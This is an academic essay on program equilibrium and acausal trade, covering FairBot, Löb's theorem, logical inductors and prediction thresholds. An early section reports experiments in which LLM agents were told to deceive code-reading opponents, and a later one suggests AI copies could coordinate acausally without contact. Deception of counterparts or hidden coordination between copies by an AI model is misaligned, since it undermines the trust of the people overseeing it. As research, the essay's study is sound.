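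### Language models as programmers and readers

In an early tournament in 2013, programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma received each other's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Language models can now write such programs and read those written by others.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the strategies' names were hidden, and for 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a random string. Models made more errors on programs that randomize.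 The opponent in this test doesn't read code, so the models didn't have to reason about programs that predict each other.

In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the program its opponent had submitted at the previous stage and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. The new program received its current opponent's code as input. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to maximize it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

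The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still adapted to each other, mostly by rewriting their own code between stages. A language model acting as judge found only 9.9% of later programs unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Repeated meetings let the agents learn from experience, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do in a single game.

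Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their payoff always took over. One deceptive agent in that game wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move. The program avoided endless recursion because it modeled the opponent with a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code.

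Glass replaced programs with strategies that players wrote in ordinary English. In each round, a language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player splits a sum of money equally with the other or keeps it all. The main tournament had nine strategies and used Claude Opus 4.6 for all 81 decisions. The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it.

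Mirror is the plain Copier written in prose. Its text allows two Mirrors either to both share or to both keep the money, and the model chose sharing. In all nine of Mirror's pairings, including the one with itself, Mirror shared exactly when the other strategy shared with it. The model could make these choices consistently because it interpreted both sides of every pairing. If two players each relied on a different model, those models would also need to make the same choice.

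## Can an agent reason about its counterpart's code without running it?

A program can reason about its counterpart's code by searching for proofs about it. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about programs because a number can encode a program's text. A proof is a finite text that a simple routine can check line by line, so the program can go through all possible texts in order until it finds a proof of the statement it needs.

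Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that works this way.

```
FairBot(other):
    if there is a proof that other(FairBot) = cooperate:
        return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

No opponent can exploit FairBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to commit first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of the roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked about this case expected both proof searches to fail.

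### A statement that makes itself true

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove a statement S whenever it can prove "if S has a proof in the system, then S is true". If the system could prove this conditional for "1 = 2", it could therefore also prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent system can't prove that it will never prove 1 = 2, which is essentially Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

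Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The two programs may have different source code.

1. If A has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so B is true. If B has a proof, A is true for the same reason.
2. A proof of "A and B" immediately gives a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
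3. The system can prove step 2 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Here, let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining these two proofs gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs cooperate when they find it. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so this argument proves Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

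The same reasoning can lead to defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program, CUPOD, that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other because a proof that they will defect causes them to do so, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled this in 2026 for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

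Proofs also let an agent exploit unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues construct PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that its counterpart cooperates with it and that its counterpart defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. To prove the second condition, it needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because it finds no proof of cooperation, and Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that no such proof exists.

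### Searches with a length limit

The FairBot above searches forever if no proof exists, so Barasz and colleagues treated it as a logical formula. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, made it a program that always halts by limiting its search to proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs defect if k is very small, but Critch proved that they always cooperate when k is above some threshold.

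In Critch's version of Löb's theorem, p(k) is a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose a proof system can show, with a single proof covering every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this with a single proof too. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes 40 binary digits when k is a trillion. For large enough k, the proof the programs need is therefore shorter than their limit.

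The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write k in a number of symbols proportional to the number of digits in k.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- It can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer.

Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof lengthens it by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues specify a system based on Peano arithmetic and prove a weaker bound for it, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs much shorter than k. They also don't use abbreviations. Their formal version, written mostly by language-model agents, has about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

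Two programs can cooperate even if their code and their limits on proof length differ. Critch proves that they will if each is sure to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, both limits are large enough, and each search allows extra length for the counterpart's code. Critch and colleagues extend the result to programs that randomize. If each program cooperates with probability 0.9 when it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least 0.9, mutual cooperation occurs at least 80% of the time.

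These programs are far from practical if they search for proofs blindly. With 100 possible characters, checking all 10²⁰ ten-character texts at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, and ten characters are too few even to prove that a constant program does what its code says. The theorem also doesn't give the threshold. Critch and colleagues note that the programs could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first. They conjecture that better search methods could make this work on an ordinary computer, though programs that rely on a particular proof may be less able to cooperate with unfamiliar code.

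### When the search finds nothing

No sound proof system can settle what every program does. If one could prove, for every program, either that the program halts or that it doesn't, a search through the system's proofs would solve the halting problem. If a program does halt, a proof can follow its run step by step to the result, but that proof may be too long for a limited search to find.

Duclaux and colleagues describe a contrarian program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no proof that short, so the program defects. A longer proof that it defects does exist. It could check every text of up to k characters and confirm that none is a valid proof.

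A sound prover, unlike a predictor that always answers, never makes a false prediction about the contrarian, because it can leave the question open. But an agent that finds no proof must still choose, and its default action may be the wrong one. Suppose a program cooperates with every counterpart except CUPOD, defecting only if it finds a proof that its counterpart is CUPOD. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot must prove, within its own limit on proof length, that the other program's search fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists, and if it doesn't, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. Of the 78 pairings of twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed, nine depend on open questions of this kind.

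In Matching Pennies, a failed proof search can decide the winner. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads if it proves that the matcher plays tails, and plays tails otherwise. The matcher plays tails if it proves that the mismatcher plays tails, and plays heads otherwise. The mismatcher can't prove that the matcher plays tails. If it did, the matcher would have to play tails, and so must have proved that the mismatcher plays tails, but the mismatcher would play heads. The mismatcher therefore plays tails. The matcher wins if its search limit is high enough to prove this, and otherwise plays heads and loses.

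Agents may also be unsure which program they face. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only a probability for each of eight possible counterparts. A program cooperated if the total probability of the counterparts it would cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80% and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that programs can't prove within their limits that another search has failed. A program like FairBot also loses its protection against exploitation when it is unsure which program it faces, because the actual counterpart may be one of the less likely ones.

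### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

When an agent knows which program it faces, it may not have had time to work out what the program does. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit too.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for such uncertainty based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only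 a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. It limits how much each efficient trader can lose, then combines all of these traders into one. Every day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices.

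The standard requires prices to settle. If a price kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The price of a provable statement approaches $1, that of a refutable statement approaches zero, and that of a statement that is neither settles strictly in between.

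Prices can also become accurate before the calculations are finished. If increasingly long programs of some easily recognized kind always cooperate, the prices of bets on their cooperation eventually approach $1 while the programs are still too slow to run. This could help an agent that will never see its counterpart act. Calibrated forecasters need to observe outcomes, and here the theorem prover supplies them by working out what other programs do.

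A program can be written to look up the market's forecast of its choice and do the opposite. Suppose that each day a new program plays heads if the price of "this program plays heads" is below 50 cents, and tails otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents over time. If it stayed at 40 cents, every program would play heads, and traders could keep buying shares for 40 cents that pay $1. If it stayed at 60 cents, every program would play tails, and traders could keep selling shares for 60 cents that turned out to be worthless. Traders can't exploit prices near 50 cents by switching abruptly from buying to selling, because their orders must change continuously with the price. The forecasts avoid contradiction, but each is still wrong by about a half, because every program plays either heads or tails.

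### One decision on one day

These guarantees concern what happens as the number of days grows without end. A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. It could price "my counterpart cooperates" at 99 cents for the first million days, whatever the counterpart's code. An agent that has to choose on day 1,000 therefore can't rely on a price just because a logical inductor produced it.

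A program also cannot calculate in general how long to wait. If it could name, for every statement, a day after which the price stays within 25 cents of its final value, it could check the price on that day and so separate all provable statements from all refutable ones. No program can do this for Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and its known convergence bounds are poor.

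Accurate prices also don't determine what two agents will do. Suppose each cooperates if the price of "the other cooperates" is above 90 cents. The price would be accurate if it were high and both cooperated, or if it were low and both defected. By contrast, Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots with high enough limits will cooperate.

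## Do these limits rule out acausal trade?

Two programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's code, but someone has to give them the code. Acausal traders are not given each other's code. *Acausal trade*, Fox's (2012) article for the LessWrong wiki, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. For example, they might live so far apart that light can never travel between them.

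In the article's main example, one agent values time and the other values space, and each may be surrounded by the resource it doesn't care about. Suppose each can either gain 1 for itself or provide 10 for the other. If both help, each gets 10 instead of 1. An agent that receives help without giving any gets 11, and one that helps without receiving any gets 0, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

To trade, each agent has to estimate:

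1. how likely it is that a suitable partner exists
2. what that partner wants
3. whether the partner will help, and how this depends on whether the agent itself helps

The third estimate is a conditional prediction, because an agent that expects help whatever it does has no selfish reason to give any. An agent might also plan to back out at the last moment. A reply on LessWrong is that a sufficiently intelligent partner would predict this too, but this reply depends on how accurately the partner predicts.

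*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) studies a simpler case, superrationality, which is Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperation between agents who reason alike. Each agent takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose, so it doesn't need a detailed model of them.

### The case against acausal trade

If agents A and B each help only when they predict the other will help, A has to predict B's prediction of A, which depends on A's prediction of B, and so on. Oesterheld calls this infinite loop the main technical difficulty of acausal trade. No program can correctly predict every counterpart, so an agent can't escape the loop that way. Acausal traders also can't learn from experience, as players in repeated games can, or read each other's code, as players in program games can.

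A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a forum post defending acausal trade, argues that most discussions hide this problem by describing two agents who model each other in detail, when an agent knows only what it can deduce about possible partners from its general picture of the universe. Two superintelligences might be able to model each other if each had a full description of the other, but they don't, and there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe.

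The post's example is a student of history who learns that a lost civilization donated to charity in exchange for apples left in particular places. The student leaves an apple, hoping the civilization's descendants still honour the trade. Another commenter points out that the descendants would check for the apple, so it would cause the donation. This differs from trade between separate universes, where neither side can check what the other has done.

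In *Diagonalization*, a post about conflict, Habryka (2025) originally claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first. A commenter replied that this need not follow unless one agent acts contrary to the other's prediction. Habryka then narrowed the claim to zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who predicts paper plays scissors. Acausal trade isn't zero-sum, so the narrower claim doesn't cover it.

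### Trading with some counterparts

A trader doesn't have to predict every program. If it can't predict a counterpart, it can decline to help and lose only that trade. The counterpart also has little reason to act contrary to predictions, since an agent that wants help benefits when others correctly predict that it will help in return.

Cooperation can have a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays true after the agents react to it. If both agents follow the rule "help if and only if the other helps", then "both help" is a fixed point. Matching Pennies has none when the players make definite choices. But mutual prediction alone is not enough for trade, because the outcome also depends on the rules the agents follow. Agents who share a reflective oracle can know the probabilities of each other's choices, and they still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they judge actions only by their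 effects.

Agents who follow the rule can avoid the infinite loop by stopping their simulations at random or by using proofs. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) argues that nested simulations are the wrong picture of acausal trade, because agents can reason about each other more efficiently. Critch recommends Payor's lemma, which has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement that both agents help, and suppose each agent helps if it can prove "if X has a proof, X is true". The lemma then implies that both agents help.

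1. If X has a proof, the weaker statement "if X has a proof, X is true" has one too.
2. Both agents can then find that proof, so they help and X is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove "if X has a proof, X is true", so both agents help.

A reviewer of Critch's post doubts that such proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend the argument far beyond simple programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proofs also have to be about the program the partner actually runs, and an agent that has no contact with its partner would have to guess what that program is.

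### How accurate does the prediction have to be?

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the counterpart's choice matches the agent's with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating then earns 3p on average, and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation is the same whether the agents agree because they are similar or because one predicts the other. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* face the same threshold. In the earlier example, they needed a 3/7 chance of a matching program. In the remaining 4/7 of cases they would agree by luck half the time, so their total chance of agreeing was 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7.

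Larger gains from trade lower the threshold. If helping costs 1 and gives the partner b, p must be above 1/2 + 1/(2b). For the agents who value time and space, b is 10 and the threshold is 55%. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent gives up 1 to provide 100, which lowers the threshold to 50.5%. Doubt about whether the partner exists raises the threshold. If the partner in the time and space example has only a 20% chance of existing, p must be above 75%.

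An agent that can help many others needs even less agreement with each. In Hofstadter's donation game, as Oesterheld adapts it, each of 20 players can either cooperate by giving $2 to every other player or take $5. Cooperating pays if it raises each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, 0.00025 percentage points would be enough. Oesterheld bases the case for superrational cooperation on these low thresholds, since a large universe may contain vast numbers of agents whose choices are weakly linked.

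A high overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because p has to hold for each choice separately. Suppose that in 100 pairs of agents, both defect in 88, both cooperate in 2, and one cooperates while the other defects in 10. The two agents make the same choice in 90% of pairs. But only 4 of the 14 cooperators have a partner who cooperates, so cooperators average a payoff of 3 × 4/14 ≈ 0.86. Of the 186 defectors, 10 have a partner who cooperates, so defectors average 1 + 4 × 10/186 ≈ 1.22.

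More accurate forecasts can even remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions who tells a player in the donation game that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now reveals almost nothing more about the others, and defecting earns $5 more than cooperating. The same would be true if the forecast were that all the others would cooperate. If everyone hears such a forecast and acts on it, they get $5 each instead of the $38 they would get by all cooperating.

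Players could avoid this by committing to cooperate before they hear the forecast. Updateless decision theory generalizes this strategy into the rule that an agent should follow the policy it would have committed to before learning what it now knows. LessWrong's article treats acausal trade as a special case of that theory.

Some experiments on people show a similar effect of information. Oesterheld cites a Prisoner's Dilemma study in which players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Acausal reasoning could explain this, although the standard explanation is that people are irrational.

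### What would a causal decision theorist say?

The 5/7 threshold assumes evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the counterpart's. A causal decision theorist can accept that p is high and still defect, because their choice has no effect on the counterpart's and defection earns more whatever the counterpart does.

Suppose an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and each gets a payoff of 3. A causal theorist would say that the agent could have got 5 by defecting, because the copy would have cooperated anyway. An evidential theorist would say that an agent who defected should have expected 1. No experiment can settle this, because the theorists disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

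Philosophers disagree about a similar case, Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take just the closed box or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one.

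Causal theorists endorse cooperation if an agent can commit to cooperating before being copied, because the commitment then causes the copies to cooperate. They can also endorse submitting a conditional cooperator in a program game, because the counterpart will read the submitted program. Neither reason applies to a distant agent that already exists independently and will never receive the program. If causal decision theory is right, a selfish agent therefore has no reason to trade acausally with that distant agent, even if both can predict each other perfectly.

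### Which results affect which kind of trade?

If evidential reasoning is acceptable, the effect of the limits depends on how much the trader is supposed to achieve. An idealized trader correctly predicts every possible counterpart and always responds optimally, while an approximate trader deals with only some counterparts and needs to be right only often enough for trading to be worthwhile.

| Result | Idealized trade | Approximate trade |
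|---|---|---|
| No program can predict every program that reacts to it | Ruled out for programs | Not ruled out, since the trader can avoid contrarian partners |
| In most games, no program that always halts can respond optimally to every program that halts against it | Ruled out for such programs | Not ruled out |
| Two agents can't both run each other's programs to the end | Ruled out if it depends on complete simulation | Possible with random stopping or proofs |
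| Wolpert's distinguishable devices can't infer each other's answers | Ruled out if the trade requires such answers, even with unlimited computing power | Not covered if answers only have to be right most of the time |
| Some games have no computable best play | Ruled out in those games | Unaffected if the trade is a single choice with clearly different payoffs |
| Players may be unable to learn to predict each other while playing optimally | Unaffected, because the traders never see each other's moves | Unaffected for the same reason |
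| Consistent beliefs exist for agents who share a reflective oracle | Shown to be consistent in theory, but only with the shared oracle | Unaffected |
| A forecaster who never sees outcomes can't guarantee a small error | No guarantee from forecasting methods | No guarantee that the estimate of p is right |
| A logical inductor's probabilities may still be wrong at any given deadline | No guarantee on the day of the choice | No guarantee on the day of the choice |

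Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's theorem don't limit acausal traders. But the traders also can't use the methods that let players get around those theorems, such as testing a hypothesis against many rounds of play.

### Agreeing on terms without contact

Under the rule "help if and only if the other helps", "both help" and "neither helps" are both fixed points. Programs that stop their simulations at random avoid the second outcome if both cooperate when they stop. Suppose A cooperates when it stops, B defects when it stops, and each run stops with probability 0.05. If A cooperates with probability a and B with probability b, then a = 0.05 + 0.95b and b = 0.95a. This gives a ≈ 0.51 and b ≈ 0.49. Average payoffs are about 2.2 for A and 2.3 for B, compared with 3 each if both always cooperated.

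People often solve coordination problems with a Schelling point, an option that stands out to everyone. Many Schelling points are social conventions, and Oesterheld notes that agents across a multiverse share no conventions. They are like two people from societies unknown to each other who meet in a narrow alley and can't tell whether to pass on the left or the right.

Another of his examples shows that a little shared information can help a lot. Twenty players each decide whether to reply to a letter, and if exactly five reply, those five get $1 billion each. If the players are in identical positions, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. But if each has a different number from 1 to 20, they can succeed every time if they all expect numbers 1 to 5 to reply.

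Acausal traders have no one to give them shared random numbers. They could all calculate the digits of π and use those, but they would have to choose the same starting digit and the same way of turning digits into actions. One agent might start with the first digit and another with the thousandth, and neither would find out.

Oesterheld suspects that this problem is limited, because most agents who care about distant places may value what happens in each place separately. The value of helping such an agent doesn't depend on what others do, so the helpers don't have to coordinate their actions. They still need to agree on how much weight to give each agent's values, and Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of those values.

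Fair weights can depend on what the agents know when they choose them. In a simplified version of Oesterheld's example, A values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and B has the opposite tastes. A distant machine will make cake of one flavour, but they don't yet know which. Equal weights seem fair, and give all the cake to whoever prefers its flavour. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, equal weights give everything to B, and A would do better not to trade. Oesterheld's solution is for both to keep to the terms they would have chosen before learning the flavour. Agents in different places would also have to agree on how much knowledge to ignore.

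Critch suggests that civilizations should look for norms that most others would accept, instead of negotiating with imagined partners one at a time. The main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another planet. The reviewer finds this plausible but far from clear, since the norms could depend on facts nobody on Earth knows. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason.

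### The advantage of being predicted

In many trades, an agent would rather be predicted than predict. In Chicken, for example, if A always goes straight and B predicts this and swerves, A gets 7 and B gets 2. B would have done better to ignore A and be the one A had to predict. But if both go straight without predicting, both get 0.

B could try to make this strategy unprofitable by refusing to swerve for agents who use it. B then has to decide which demands are unfair, and A may use a different standard. In *Acausal trade*, a series of forum posts, Armstrong (2017) lists incompatible ideas of fairness among the reasons trades might fail.

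More computing power can also be a disadvantage. A commenter on *Diagonalization* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent could work out what the predictor will do, then take both boxes. But the predictor fills the closed box only if it can tell that the agent will leave the open one. So to get the closed box filled, the agent has to keep its reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow. This means a weaker agent can sometimes trade with a much stronger one, if the stronger one chooses to be predictable.

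Predicting others also takes resources. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* worries that civilizations could benefit from trade without spending resources to simulate anyone, which might make the whole system break down. Another suggests helping a simulated civilization only if it helps the civilizations that it simulates. But checking this requires simulating the other civilization's own simulations, which takes more resources.

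### Estimating p without feedback

*Who's afraid of acausal trades* replies to worries about uncertainty by pointing out that every trade is a bet. A buyer can't be certain that a seller will deliver, and pays less when the risk is higher. But an ordinary buyer can learn from earlier purchases how often sellers deliver. An acausal trader never finds out whether its estimate of p was right, so it has to base the estimate on general reasoning about what agents are like.

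Acausal trade has the best chance of working between copies. The post argues that AI systems could be good candidates because many will be copies or close variants of each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that agents can become similar by independently finding the same solution to a problem. But the link it proves between an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment could be far too weak to raise p from 50% to 71%.

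Telling players that they reason alike doesn't ensure that they will choose alike. When Hofstadter asked 20 friends and colleagues to play a version of the donation game, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Two players chosen at random would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time. One player, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone else thought as he did. He leaned towards cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate, and then defected because that paid more. He used similarity to predict how many would cooperate, but didn't treat his own choice as evidence about theirs.

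Weak links between many agents are even harder to estimate than strong links between copies. Armstrong models traders as agents in separate rooms, each of whom exists with some probability and can act only in its own room. If fewer agents take part, the rest also have less reason to contribute, which he calls a "double decrease". For example, if each agent's contribution were proportional to the number taking part, 100 agents might give 100 units each, for a total of 10,000, while 50 agents would give only 50 each, for a total of 2,500. There could be so many possible agents that much trade happens anyway, but Armstrong warns that these partners exist only in the trader's head.

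Some agents might even be less likely to help if the trader helps. Oesterheld argues that such negative links can't be strong on average among many agents. If helping counts as 1 and not helping as 0, each agent's variance is at most 1/4. The variance of the total number of helpers among n agents can't be negative, so the average covariance between two agents must be at least −1/(4(n − 1)). On average, an agent's covariances with the others therefore add up to at least −1/4, but they could add up to as much as (n − 1)/4. An agent that doesn't know whether its links are positive or negative might take this as a reason to help. Oesterheld acknowledges that the argument depends on how likely the agent thinks each pattern of links is.

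The argument also assumes that helping one partner doesn't harm another. Commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* object that for every imagined partner who would reward an action, you can imagine another who wants the opposite. For example, some distant civilizations might donate to a good charity in return for an apple in a certain spot, while others might hate having one there. Without evidence about which kind is more common, an agent can't tell whether putting the apple there would be a good trade.
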